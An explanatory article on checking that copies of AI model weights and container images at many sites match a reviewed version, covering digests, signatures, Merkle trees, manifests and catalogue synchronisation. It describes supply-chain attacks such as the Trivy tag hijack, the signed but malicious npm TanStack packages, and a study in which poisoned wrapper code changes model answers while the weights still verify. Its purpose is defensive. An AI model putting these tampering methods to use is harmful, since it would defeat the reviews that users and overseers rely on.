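# Ensuring that distributed copies of AI model weights and container images match the reviewed version

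## What does it mean for a distributed copy to match the reviewed version?

In artificial intelligence, copy verification means checking that the models and programs at many computing sites are the same as the version that someone examined and approved. A developer, public agency or research federation typically reviews a model once, and may test it for dangerous abilities, scan its program files for malware or check its licence. Copies then go to data centres and cloud providers whose staff took no part in the review.

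The reviewed version is the exact set of files that a named reviewer examined and approved. A site is a data centre or cloud provider that holds and runs its own copy. The reviewer's findings apply to that copy only if it is the same as the reviewed version, and nobody can tell by looking. When Google released a library for signing models in April 2025, it called models "an uninspectable collection of weights" and warned that an attacker could tamper with them to serious effect.

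### What the sites receive

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, which the research organisation RAND describes as "all learnable parameters derived by training the model on massive datasets". They are stored in large files that a program must load before they can be used. That program is usually distributed as a container image, which packages it with the files it needs. A machine stores the image as layers and runs it in isolation from other programs. A virtual machine image also includes an operating system. EGI's *Virtual Machine Images*, a guide from a European federation of research-computing providers, describes it as the template for the disk from which a new virtual machine starts.

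A registry is a server that stores images or models and serves them by name. A registry for models is commonly called a "model hub", and Hugging Face is the best-known public one. EGI's registry holds both container images and virtual machine images, and EGI automatically sends the basic images it builds to all the federation's providers. EGI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 23 certified sites.

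### Hashes, digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes any string of bytes and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, the usual choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is one line of text or a 5 GB file, and software writes them as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so a digest can serve as a name for the exact bytes that produced it.

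The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors*, part of the common standard for container images, sets out how to check a copy. The receiver starts with an expected size and an expected digest. It compares the size first, which exposes a transfer that broke off early before anyone spends time hashing. It then computes

D = "sha256:" + Encode(H(C))

where C is the bytes received, H is the hash function and Encode writes the result as text. The copy passes if D equals the expected digest. The source of the bytes need not be trustworthy for this to work, but the expected digest has to arrive by a secure route. A site that downloads a file and its digest from the same server gains little protection against an intruder there, because whoever can replace the file can replace the digest too.

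The choice of hash function also matters. SLSA is an open framework of security levels for building and distributing software. Its attack catalogue, *Threats & mitigations*, includes a case where an attacker swaps a benign file for a malicious one with the same digest under MD5, an older hash function that cryptographers have broken. Reviewed software is especially exposed because an author who can prepare two files with the same digest can submit the harmless one for review and distribute the other.

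A digest identifies content, but showing who vouches for it takes a digital signature. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature over some data and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that data with the matching private key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a manifest, a list of all the files in a model with the digest of each. (Other schemes combine the digests in a Merkle tree.) A valid signature shows that the model came from the expected source and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, provided that nobody else could use the private key and that the checker has the right public key.

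### Why a tag can change its meaning and a digest cannot

People seldom type 64-character digests. They use tags, human-readable version names such as "1.4" or "latest". The two lines below both fetch a container image, the first by tag and the second by digest (shortened here):

```
docker pull lab/model-server:1.4
docker pull lab/model-server@sha256:94a0...ea1a
```

On the first command, the registry looks up which content currently carries the label 1.4 and delivers it. The label's owner, or anyone who has stolen the owner's password, can later attach the label to other content, and the same command will then fetch a different program without warning. The second command contains the expected digest, which nobody can move to new content because new content would have a new digest. If the registry sends anything else, the receiving software computes a different digest and rejects the download.

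Moving a tag can also leave a group of machines running a mix of old and new code, as *Images* in the Kubernetes documentation warns. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across many machines. By default, it does not contact the registry if a machine already holds an image under an ordinary version tag. A machine that fetched version 1.4 before the tag moved therefore keeps the old content, while a machine that joins afterward receives the new content.

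In March 2026, an attacker exploited movable tags to target Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the attacker used stolen credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of a component that runs Trivy inside automated build jobs. The attacker copied author names, dates and descriptions from the original releases. Jobs that referred to a redirected tag kept running with no indication that the code had changed.

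The same campaign reached Docker Hub, the largest public registry of container images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) records that the attacker pointed the "latest" tag at malicious content again on 20 March, after Aqua's first clean-up.

Some registries let owners freeze a tag, and Docker offers this on Docker Hub as a beta feature. Freezing helps prevent accidental overwriting, but the user still depends on the registry to enforce it, and a tag can be frozen after an attacker has already moved it. During the Trivy attack, GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside each poisoned tag. Aqua Security suspects that the attacker may have deliberately locked the tags after moving them.

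One tag can cover several images for different kinds of processor. Docker's *Image digests* gives an example in which a tag points to a list, and the list points to one image for Intel-type processors and another for ARM processors. The list and the two images each have their own digest. A reviewer who tests only the Intel-type image but approves the list's digest has also approved an ARM image that they never ran.

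### An example with 12 sites

Suppose a developer has a language model with 400 GB of weights, split into 80 files of 5 GB each. One container image holds the program that loads the weights and answers requests, along with its small configuration files. On 1 June, a named reviewer approves exactly these 80 files and this image. The developer then sends copies to 12 sites, each under different management.

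After copying, the 12 sites hold a total of 960 weight files (4.8 TB) and 12 copies of the container image. All 12 sites match the reviewed version only if every file and image matches its counterpart in the version the reviewer approved. If one file is altered at one site, that site no longer matches, and checking the other 11 would not reveal the change.

### From review to use

The first opportunity for a change comes right after the review. SLSA describes a contributor who gets approval for a harmless version and then modifies it before release. A developer can also cause a mismatch innocently, by training the model for one more day or uploading from the wrong folder, and the 80 file names will still be identical. If the reviewer records the files' digests at approval, any later difference is detectable.

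The publisher uploads the files to a registry, where an intruder with stolen credentials can upload different ones. Docker Hub accepted the malicious Trivy images because they were uploaded with Aqua's own credentials and, as Docker concedes, looked like normal activity. Registry staff could also change the files. SLSA gives the example of an employee of a code-hosting company who serves a malicious version to one chosen customer and the regular version to everyone else. In an attack like this, a successful check at one of the 12 sites is no evidence about the others.

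Replication, the copying of catalogued artefacts to many sites, usually runs on a schedule and often passes through mirrors, which are servers that keep local copies. If a mirror was last updated on 30 May, it serves the previous version of the model. Those files are complete, undamaged and perhaps validly signed, but they are not the ones approved on 1 June. Mirrors can also preserve bad content. After Aqua deleted the malicious images from Docker Hub, Docker still had to tell customers to search their own mirrors and caches for three digests. Users do not always know a mirror's operator, either. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* cites a researcher who ran mirrors of several popular package registries and could have served malicious packages from them.

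If the connection drops after 3 GB of a 5 GB download, the size check catches it. A damaged file of the right length passes the size check but fails the digest check. The person downloading can also request the wrong thing, such as a package with a deceptively similar name, and receive a perfect copy of it.

Many sites then convert the files they receive. A provider may need a virtual machine image in a different disk format from the one supplied. Converting it changes the file's bytes and therefore its digest, even if the machine behaves identically. A site short of memory may store the weights at lower precision, which changes their values. A digest comparison fails in both cases, and the failure alone does not show whether the conversion was harmful.

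The operator controls the disk and can still edit files on it after the download check has passed. EGI recommends a single disk partition partly so that the provider can resize it and modify files in it if needed. Start-up can also change the machine, since all EGI cloud providers support cloud-init, a tool that can create users, run scripts and install packages as a virtual machine starts. The resulting machine differs from its image by design, even though the stored image still has the right digest.

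The running program may keep the weights in memory for weeks. An operator, or an intruder with the operator's privileges, can alter that memory, load an extra file that changes the model's behaviour, or send users' requests to a different model. The 80 files on disk would still match the reviewed version.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

Saying that a site's copy matches the reviewed version can therefore mean at least four things. Each needs its own evidence, and each can be true while something else is wrong.

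| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same bytes: the copy is identical to the file with a given digest | The site recomputes the digest and compares it with one from a trusted route | The digest may belong to a file that nobody reviewed |
| Right signer: the expected person or organisation signed for this digest | A signature that fits the signer's public key | A thief may have used the key, or the signer may have signed another version |
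| Reviewed content: this is the digest of what the reviewer examined | A signed statement from the reviewer that names the digest | The approved copy may sit on disk while the machine runs something else |
| Now running: the machine is executing this program with these weights | Hardware-signed evidence of what the machine has loaded, known as remote attestation | The reviewer may have missed a fault |

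The Trivy case shows the difference between the first claim and the second. A user who always requested the malicious 0.69.4 image by its digest would have received the same malware each time. Docker recommends requesting images by digest, but adds that doing so does not show whether a trusted party built them.

Content that nobody approved can still carry a valid signature from the right source. This happened on 11 May 2026 in an attack on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers compromised 84 package files across 42 packages of the TanStack project. They proposed a code change, and a badly configured automatic job ran it with the project's own privileges. Their code put malicious files in a shared cache. When the project's release job later used that cache, the attackers' code ran inside the job, read a temporary credential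 from the machine's memory and published the malicious packages under the project's identity.

Those packages carried signed provenance attestations, which are statements about where and how the packages were made. The signatures were valid, and the attestations correctly named the project, the release job and the build service. A user who required the expected build service would have accepted the packages. SLSA attributes the failure to weak isolation between build jobs, and argues that a build service meeting its stricter Level 3 would have blocked this route. Level 3 does not rule out malicious source code, however.

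In the 12-site example, accepting only digests on the reviewer's own signed list would have stopped this kind of substitution, because no reviewer had approved the substituted files. An attacker could then target the list itself, and SLSA advises requiring two people to approve any change to such recorded expectations. Sites must also check that the digest they match on the list belongs to the model they requested. A developer may sign dozens of models, so a site that requests the model approved on 1 June could receive a different one from the same developer, also with a valid signature.

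The fourth claim is the hardest for an outsider to check. A site can send the developer all 80 correct digests while its machines answer requests with a different model. Without evidence from the hardware, the developer can rely only on the operator's statements and logs.

Even if all four claims hold, they show only that the copies are identical to the reviewed version, not that the version is safe. If the reviewer overlooked a hidden behaviour in the weights, all 12 sites have it too. The review itself can also be worthless. SLSA's list of threats it does not address includes reviewers who approve changes without reading them and malicious code written to look benign. A match does mean that the reviewer's findings apply at every matching site. If someone discovers a fault in September, the developer can search for the digests to find which sites have the faulty files.

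## How can hundreds of gigabytes of weights be given one identity?

The reviewer in the 12-site example approved 80 weight files and one container image. A record of that approval could contain 81 separate digests, but a single digest that covers everything is easier to publish, sign and compare. The reviewer can compute it by hashing all 400 GB as one long file, or by hashing the pieces separately and then hashing the list of results. Registries, signing tools and model hubs mostly work with pieces, because many processor cores can then share the work and a small change doesn't require rehashing everything.

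### Sequential hashing

SHA-256 has at its core a compression function, which turns an input of fixed length into a short output. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, describe the usual way of extending such a function to files of any length, known as the Merkle–Damgård construction. The software pads the data to a whole number of blocks (64 bytes each for SHA-256) and processes the blocks in order. Each step combines one block with the result of the step before:

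s(i) = f(s(i−1), B(i))

Here B(i) is block number i, f is the compression function and s(0) is a fixed starting value. The last result is the digest.

Hashing a file one block at a time needs very little memory because the computer holds only the current block and the latest result, so a laptop can hash a file much larger than its memory. However, each step must wait for the previous one, so a machine with 64 cores hashes a single stream no faster than a machine with one. At an assumed speed of 2 GB/s, one core takes 200 seconds to hash 400 GB.

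The real speed depends on the hash function and the processor. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a language model they list at 8.6 GB, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, or about 0.33 GB/s. At that rate, the 400 GB model would take 20 minutes. SHA-256 is generally faster than this because recent Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for it.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in 1979, removes the need to work in order. Suppose a file has four blocks, B1 to B4. The software hashes each block separately, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two results of that:

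```
a = h(B1)     b = h(B2)     c = h(B3)     d = h(B4)
p = h(a, b)                 q = h(c, d)
root = h(p, q)
```

The digests a, b, c and d are the leaves of the tree, and the root serves as the digest of the whole file. If someone changes B3, c changes, which changes q, which changes the root. The values a, b, d and p stay the same, so anyone who kept them can compute the new root with three hashes, without rereading B1, B2 or B4.

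The tree also lets someone check one block without the rest of the file. A person who has only the root and receives B3 needs two more values, d and p. They compute c from B3, q from c and d, and the root from p and q. If the result equals the root they already trusted, B3 is genuine.

With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the default that Gan and Ghodsi use, the 400 GB model has about 49 million leaves. The tree has 26 levels above them, since 2^26 is the smallest power of two larger than 49 million. The proof for each block is therefore 26 digests of 32 bytes, or 832 bytes in total. A site could use these proofs to reject a damaged block on arrival instead of discovering the damage at the end of a 5 GB file. Storing all the leaf digests takes about 1.6 GB, and the hashing above the leaves adds less than 1% to the work.

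A Merkle root depends on both the data and how the software builds the tree. Changing the block size, the hash function, or the rule for levels with an odd number of digests gives a different root for the same file. (Gan and Ghodsi add a padding digest to such levels.) Two correctly working programs can therefore compute different roots for identical files, so a published root is of little use unless the publisher also states the exact method.

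### Lattice hashing

Lattice hashing also starts by hashing the blocks separately, but then adds the results together instead of arranging them in a tree. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes a version called LtHash, which the company used to check changes to a configuration database as machines passed them on to one another. With k blocks, M(1) to M(k), and with each block's position included, the formula is:

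LtHash = h(1 ‖ M(1)) + h(2 ‖ M(2)) + ... + h(k ‖ M(k))   (mod q)

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the position number to the block before hashing. The function h outputs a list of numbers, and these lists are added entry by entry. LtHash outputs 1,024 16-bit numbers (2 KB in total) and sets q to 2^16, so any sum above 65,535 wraps around.

Updating the hash takes very little computation. Facebook gives the example of a table whose three rows contain "apple", "orange" and "banana". To change row 2 to "peach", the software subtracts the hash of row 2 containing "orange" from the table's hash and adds the hash of row 2 containing "peach". This takes the same amount of work for three rows as for three billion, and the software doesn't need to store a tree.

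The position numbers are necessary because addition gives the same total in any order. In a toy version with two numbers in each row and q = 10, if block A hashes to (3, 8) and block B hashes to (9, 4), the total is (2, 2) in either order. Without position numbers, someone could swap two blocks of a model's weights, which would probably damage the model, without changing the digest. When the position is part of the input, A has unrelated hashes in positions 1 and 2, so a swap changes the total.

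This detail is easy to get wrong. Gan and Ghodsi write that they join each block to its block index to prevent reordering, but their pseudocode for one variant adds only the number of the layer that contains the block. Software written from that pseudocode would not detect that two blocks within a layer had been swapped.

The length of the output matters too. An attacker who can vary many blocks can look for a combination that adds up to a chosen total, and the cryptographer David Wagner published a fast method for this in 2002. With enough blocks to vary, the method takes roughly 2^(2√n) steps for an n-bit total. That is about 2^256 steps for Facebook's 2 KB output, which is far out of reach. For the 64-byte output that Gan and Ghodsi use, it is about 2^45 steps, which a well-equipped attacker could manage.

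A reviewed model should not change, so quick hash updates matter little and a Merkle tree is the safer choice. Lattice hashing is more useful for training data, which Gan and Ghodsi hash in the random order that the training program loads it.

### Image manifests and model manifests

Most tools use a simpler structure than a full tree. They hash each file, list the digests in a manifest, and then identify or sign the manifest.

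The Open Container Initiative (OCI) specifies a manifest for container images, written in JSON, a plain-text data format. The manifest has one entry for the image's configuration and one for each layer, and each entry gives a type, a size in bytes and a digest. Hashing the manifest produces another digest, which OpenTelemetry, a project that standardises monitoring data, defines as the digest "by which the container image is known".

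Changing a byte in any layer changes that layer's digest, which changes the manifest and therefore the image's digest. The order of the layers also matters, because each layer adds or replaces files on top of the ones before it. A manifest can also contain annotations, which are short notes about the image, and editing one changes the image's digest even though the program inside is the same.

OCI allows other content in this format, so a developer could store the 80 weight files as 80 layers. The model would then have a single digest, like an image, and a manifest well under 100 KB. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) is developing a common standard, ModelPack, so that different companies' tools can exchange models packaged in a similar way.

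The OpenSSF Model Signing format uses the kind of signed manifest described earlier. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a program for signing models, records each file's path and digest. Hashing this manifest gives the model a short name, provided everyone sorts and formats the manifest in the same way. Sites still have to decide separately whose signature to accept.

The files need a joint signature because separate signatures don't show that the files belong together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users can mix and match files signed individually. A site could end up with 79 weight files from the June release and one from May. All 80 signatures would be valid, but nobody would have reviewed that combination.

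To check a model, the program makes a new manifest from the files in the folder and compares it with the signed one. In Red Hat's demonstration with an IBM language model, deleting one small file, config.json, after signing makes the check fail even though all the weights are intact. An extra file also changes the manifest, unless it belongs to Git, a widely used version-control system whose files the program leaves out by default. A site should therefore make sure that its software never loads anything from Git's folders.

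Publishers can use either SHA-256 or BLAKE2 as the hash function, and can hash each file whole or in shards (sections of a file). Sharding lets several cores hash the same file at once. As with Merkle trees, the manifest depends on these settings, so the site has to use the same ones as the publisher.

### How Hugging Face identifies large files

Large models usually come in many files, partly because hubs limit file sizes. In April 2025, Hugging Face's limit was 50 GB per file and its recommended size was around 20 GB, according to Red Hat. A 400 GB model would have needed at least eight files.

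Hugging Face stores large files with a protocol called Xet, which has its own method of hashing. *XET* (Denis, 2026), a draft standard still in progress, describes the method in full. The software first cuts a file into chunks at places that depend on the content. It keeps a 64-bit number that it updates with every byte it reads, and it ends the chunk when the first 16 bits of that number are all zero. A chunk must be between 8 KiB and 128 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), except that the last one in a file can be smaller. The target size is 64 KiB, so the 400 GB model would have about six million chunks.

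Splitting files at boundaries that depend on their content is meant to avoid storing the same data twice. With fixed-size blocks, inserting one byte near the start of a file shifts the data in every later block, so each of those blocks gets a new digest. Content-based boundaries soon fall at the same points in the data as before, so the hub has to store only the chunk or chunks around the change.

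The software hashes each chunk with BLAKE3 and combines the results in a tree whose nodes have between two and nine branches. It uses one fixed key for chunks and another for the nodes above them. Without some such distinction, an attacker could join the digests a and b in the four-block example and present them as a block of the file. That block's digest would be p, so a file with different content would have the same root.

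Xet's hashes are inconvenient for a reviewer. An ordinary BLAKE3 program does not produce them, because it builds a different tree and does not use Xet's keys. Xet also reorders the bytes when it displays a hash, so a hash that starts with the bytes 00 01 02 03 04 05 06 07 appears as 0706050403020100. Hugging Face's *Upload Protocol* also requires the plain SHA-256 digest of each file, which the uploader records in a small pointer file in the model's repository. This digest is the better value to write in a review, because almost any computer can recompute it with standard tools.

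A Git commit identifier covers all the pointer files and small text files in a repository, so it is a convenient name for a whole model. But Git has traditionally computed these identifiers with SHA-1, and researchers have found pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 digest. A signed list of SHA-256 digests gives stronger protection.

### The cost of hashing 400 GB

A site can hash many of the 80 files at once. At the assumed 2 GB/s per core, five cores can hash 10 GB/s, which is a plausible read speed for fast storage. Reading 400 GB at that speed takes 40 seconds, and adding cores does not shorten this because storage speed is the limit. On storage that delivers 1 GB/s, the same check takes almost seven minutes.

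The delay from the check therefore depends on when the site hashes the files. A site that hashes everything before loading the model may have to read all 400 GB twice. Hashing the data during loading avoids most of the extra time, but the site must then wait for the comparison to finish before it lets the model answer any requests.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights after they reach the GPU, the type of processor that usually runs AI models. It does this partly for speed and partly because some newer machines copy weights from storage directly into GPU memory. The CPU never handles weights copied this way, so it cannot hash them.

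This is harder than hashing a file because a program such as PyTorch, a common framework for running models, may scatter a model's layers across GPU memory. Sentry has three ways of dealing with that:

| Layout | How it hashes the weights | Extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all layers into one continuous area and builds a single tree | 8,623 MB |
| Per-layer | Builds a tree for each layer and combines the roots | 54 MB |
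| In-place | Looks up where each layer is and hashes its blocks there | 54 MB |

The coalesced layout needs twice the model's memory, which would be impractical for a model that already fills its GPUs. The per-layer layout is usually the slowest, but it gives a digest for every layer. This helps when someone retrains a few layers and wants to show that the others are unchanged.

Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, with ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD processor. The in-place layout was fastest in most tests. With Merkle trees, it was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU. The smallest speedup was for the small GPT2 model with SHA-256, and the largest was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3.

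The larger figure partly reflects how slowly the CPU computes SHA-3. For SHA-256, which the CPU computes with its special instructions, the speed-up on the same GPU ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across all models and layouts. The comparison also favours the GPU because the CPU baseline hashed each model as a single stream. A site that hashes 80 files in parallel on 64 cores would have a much faster baseline.

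Gan and Ghodsi also ran Sentry on three other NVIDIA GPUs and got identical digests on all of them, which matters if 12 sites have different hardware. Hashing GPT2-XL in place with SHA-256 was 52 times faster on the A100, a data-centre GPU, than on the CPU. Sentry does not yet support GPUs from other manufacturers.

The largest model in these tests, GPT2-XL, is 8.6 GB, about one forty-sixth the size of the 400 GB model, and fits easily on one GPU. The larger model would need at least nine 48 GB GPUs. Programs that run such models often split individual layers between GPUs, and a checker would then have to reassemble the pieces in a fixed order to get the same root at every site.

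Measurements on models of several hundred gigabytes are scarce. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives theoretical limits of up to 3 TB/s for memory on a high-end GPU and 32 GB/s for the PCIe 5.0 connection between main memory and the GPU. At those speeds, reading 400 GB of weights within GPU memory would take 0.13 seconds, if one GPU could hold them, and moving them there over one connection would take 12.5 seconds. Real hashing would take longer. Storage at 10 GB/s needs 40 seconds to deliver the weights, so a faster hash would hardly shorten the first load. GPU hashing is more useful for rechecking weights already in GPU memory.

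A site cannot compare Sentry's result with the SHA-256 digest of a weight file, because Sentry hashes the layers in memory and leaves out the rest of the file. Its three layouts can also give different roots for the same model, because they differ in how they divide the layers into blocks or combine the digests. A developer who wants sites to check weights in GPU memory has to compute and publish a second digest.

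### Which files the identity has to cover

A digest protects only the files that went into it. The weights are by far the largest part of a model, but several small files also affect its answers:

| Component | What it does | What a change could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers set by training | Almost any change in behaviour |
| Configuration | Gives the model's structure and settings, such as the maximum input length | Worse answers, often without an error message |
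| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbers that the model processes | One word reaches the model as another |
| Chat template | Marks who wrote each message and can add standing instructions | A hidden instruction in every conversation |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights on top of the main ones | Loss of safety training |
| Loading code | Runs the model, prepares its input and may edit its output | Answers altered after the model produces them |

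Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied what can happen when a site verifies only the weights. In 15 deployments of language models and models that also handle images, they left the models unchanged but altered the wrapper (code that prepares the input and processes the output) and the metadata it reads. Under certain conditions, the two changes together altered the answers that users saw. A check of the weights would have passed each time.

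Arif and colleagues split the change between the two files so that someone who inspected either file alone would be less likely to notice it. This is a reason to review the files together as well as sign them together. A complete manifest would expose a wrapper replaced after the review, but not a harmful one that the reviewer had approved.

The OpenSSF format can cover everything in the table, and Maruseac and colleagues mention configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as possible contents. The publisher still has to put all the relevant files in the folder before signing it. Adapters are easy to miss because teams often store them separately and load them when the program starts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that avoids this omission by hashing the main weights and the adapter together at start-up. A separate signed statement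 covers the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model.

In the 12-site example, the configuration files are inside the container image, so the image's digest covers them. But one digest for the image and another for the weights would still allow a site to combine the approved image with a different approved model. To prevent this, the developer can write one more manifest that lists everything (digests shortened here):

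```
weights/part-01      sha256:3fc1...07be
...
weights/part-80      sha256:d25a...916c
container image      sha256:94a0...ea1a
start-up settings    sha256:6b0e...42f8
```

The digest of this short file identifies the whole reviewed version. The last line covers the start-up options because they can select another chat template, load an adapter or turn off a filter. Settings that have to differ between sites, such as network addresses and passwords, should stay out of the manifest. Otherwise, each of the 12 sites would have a different digest, even if they all ran the reviewed version.

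## How do catalogues copy images to many sites and keep them current?

One digest can identify the whole reviewed version, but the 12 sites still have to obtain the files and find out when the developer replaces them. Federations usually handle this with a catalogue, a central list of the artefacts that sites should hold. A program compares each site's copies with the catalogue, fetches any that are missing and removes any that are no longer listed.

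In a pull design, each site fetches changes at regular intervals. In a push design, a central service sends changes to the sites. In an on-demand design, a machine fetches a file only when a program opens it. The choice affects how long the sites hold different versions, what happens during a network failure and how quickly a withdrawn image disappears.

### Signed image lists in the EGI Federated Cloud

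EGI connects research clouds in several countries through a single login system, while each provider keeps complete control of its own services. Users belong to virtual organisations (VOs), one for each research community. The providers run OpenStack, open-source software for running clouds. Users start virtual machines from images in OpenStack's catalogue, Glance, so distributing an image means copying it to each provider's Glance.

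EGI's earlier system had a central catalogue called AppDB. When an author published a virtual machine image there, AppDB produced a signed list with that image as its only entry. The manager of a VO could also endorse a selection of images, which AppDB then published as a VO-wide list for the providers. The lists used a format from HEPiX, a forum for computing staff at particle-physics laboratories. EGI's *VO Image List Format* defines several dozen fields. These matter most for checking a copy:

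| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A long code, meant to be unique, for the list and for each image |
| Version | A version number for the list and one for each image |
| Expiry date | The date after which sites should no longer trust the list, and a separate date for each image |
| Address | Where to download the image |
| Size | The length of the image file in bytes |
| Digest | The SHA-512 digest of the image file |
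| Format | The disk format, such as OVA |
| Endorser | The name and certificate authority of the signer |

AppDB measured the size and computed the digest itself when the author published the image. The list contained only the image's address, so the file could be on any server. The digest would show if the file had been replaced after publication, but not before.

The endorser field named the AppDB service, even on lists a VO manager had put together. A valid signature showed that AppDB had issued the list. Sites had to rely on AppDB's own access controls to ensure that the right manager had chosen the images.

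An image's author set it to expire 3, 6, 9 or 12 months after publication. The list had its own expiry date, but the example in EGI's documentation is 31 December 2499. A date that far away does not stop an attacker from serving an old list with a valid signature.

### How vmcatcher and cloudkeeper updated the sites

A provider needed software to read these lists. HEPiX's *vmcatcher* describes a program that stores subscriptions in much the same way as a podcast reader. It worked as follows:

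1. The site's administrator entered the certificate details of a person or service whose lists the site would accept.
2. The program downloaded the list and checked that its signature came from that certificate holder.
3. The administrator chose images from the list.
4. The program downloaded each image to a temporary folder, computed its SHA-512 digest and moved the file to the site's cache if the digest matched.
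5. The program then ran a command of the site's choice, for example to copy the image into Glance.

By default, vmcatcher rechecked the digests of cached images each time it ran. It moved an image to a separate folder if the file was corrupt or the current list no longer included it. It then ran the site's command again so that the site could remove the image from its catalogue too.

Administrators could weaken these checks, for example by using an option that accepted whoever had signed the first list. HEPiX calls this option less secure and recommends it mainly for testing. vmcatcher also did not always reject expired lists. In HEPiX's own example, it imported a list on 16 April 2011 that had expired on 13 April.

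By August 2017, EGI was using a synchronisation program called cloudkeeper. EGI's *Federated Cloud OpenStack Appliance* describes a ready-made virtual machine that providers could install to run it. In the 2017 edition, cloudkeeper replaced an older program, atrope. According to EGI's *VM Image synchronisation*, the appliance downloaded the site's chosen lists every four hours and verified their signatures. It then looked for changes, downloaded any new images and updated Glance.

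The Cloudkeeper Project lists support for OpenStack, OpenNebula and Amazon Web Services. Its program can convert an image to a format that the site's cloud accepts, which changes the file's digest. The program checks the image list's signature unless the administrator turns this off, but the project's documentation does not mention comparing a downloaded image with the SHA-512 digest in the list. Without that comparison, a site could use a file that someone had replaced, even if the list was genuine.

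EGI advised providers to reserve about 100 GB of disk space for downloaded images. The 400 GB model in the 12-site example would need four times as much, and more during an update if the site keeps the old version until the new one passes its checks.

### The Artefact Registry and central synchronisation

EGI's current catalogue is the Artefact Registry, which runs on Harbor, an open-source registry. EGI divides it into projects and decides who can upload to each one based on their role in a VO. EGI builds its own basic images automatically with Packer, which creates machine images from templates, and Ansible, which installs and configures the software in them. It rebuilds these images regularly to avoid known vulnerabilities, but a review of an earlier version does not automatically cover the new one.

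The registry can hold any kind of file, and EGI uses annotations in the manifest to decide which ones to copy. An image needs an annotation called `eu.egi.cloud.tag` to be synchronised. EGI also expects annotations for the disk format, processor architecture and operating system, among other details. An abridged version of EGI's example for AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, looks like this:

```
eu.egi.cloud.tag                     2025-06-10-7b98c834
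org.openstack.glance.disk_format     qcow2
org.openstack.glance.architecture    x86_64
org.openstack.glance.os_version      9
org.opencontainers.image.revision    7b98c834862f...
```

The last eight characters of the tag match the start of the revision, which is the Git commit of the build scripts. A reviewer can use this to find the scripts. But the uploader writes the annotations, so they do not prove that the image came from those scripts.

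EGI has also taken over the synchronisation. EGI's *Catch-all components* explains that each provider has one configuration file in a shared Git repository, which lists the virtual organisations the provider supports and the disk formats it prefers. The provider proposes a change to this file, and once EGI accepts it, an automatic job applies the change and starts copying images. EGI's service account needs permission to manage images in the provider's Glance.

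Providers can opt out of image synchronisation, although EGI's monitoring may then report a fault because the images are missing. They can also run the synchronisation program themselves. EGI now names atrope as the program for this, although cloudkeeper had replaced atrope in 2017.

EGI's documentation of the new system does not mention a signature check or a digest comparison between the registry and Glance. The program's own description, *atrope* by alvarolopez, does not mention them either, and it lists only HEPiX image lists as a supported source. Finding out whether the version that EGI runs performs these checks would therefore require reading that version's code.

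An intruder who gains permission to upload to a project can publish a different image with its own correct digest. In the earlier system, the site could reject a list that AppDB hadn't signed.

Central operation makes a mismatch caused by a mistake in one provider's setup less likely, since EGI maintains the program for everyone. But someone who stole the central credentials could change the images at many providers at once, without breaking into each one separately.

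### CernVM-FS

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, distributes software for its experiments through a read-only file system called CernVM-FS. A folder such as `/cvmfs/atlas.cern.ch` looks like an ordinary folder containing a complete software collection, but its files are downloaded over the network when a program opens them.

In CernVM-FS, all new data comes from one publisher, called Stratum 0. Replica servers, called Stratum 1, copy everything it publishes. Proxy servers at each site cache the files that local machines request. Blomer (2020) counted more than a billion files, about 10 large replicas and 400 site caches in *CernVM-FS Status and Container Integration Update*.

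According to CernVM-FS's *Creating a Repository (Stratum 0)*, the publisher starts a new revision by opening a transaction, then changes the files in a temporary layer, tests the result and either publishes or discards it. Publication happens in a single step, so no half-finished revision goes out. The software compresses each new or changed file and stores it under a name that is the hash of the compressed data. Catalogues record the folder structure and the hashes, and a short manifest contains the hash of the top catalogue.

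This is a Merkle tree with files in place of the fixed-size blocks described earlier. CernVM-FS's *Security Considerations* sets out how a client, the program on a user's machine, checks it. The client starts with a public master key, which its administrator must install by a separate route, and works down:

```
master key         checks the signature on a whitelist of certificates
whitelist          confirms the certificate of the repository
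certificate        checks the signature on the manifest
manifest           gives the hash of the top catalogue
catalogues         give the hashes of all the files
```

The client checks the hash of every file it downloads, so a malicious replica or proxy can withhold a file but cannot substitute another one unnoticed. This check works without encryption, and by default the files travel over unencrypted HTTP. *Security in the CernVM File System* confirms that the system has required signatures and hashes on all its data since its early days. The client also rejects any revision older than the one in its cache.

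The two levels of keys make it easier to recover if the repository key is stolen. The publisher's machine needs that key to sign each revision, so an intruder there could steal it. If that happens, the owner can replace the key and sign a new whitelist with the master key, without changing anything on the clients. CernVM-FS recommends storing the master key on a smart card, which can sign files but never reveals the key.

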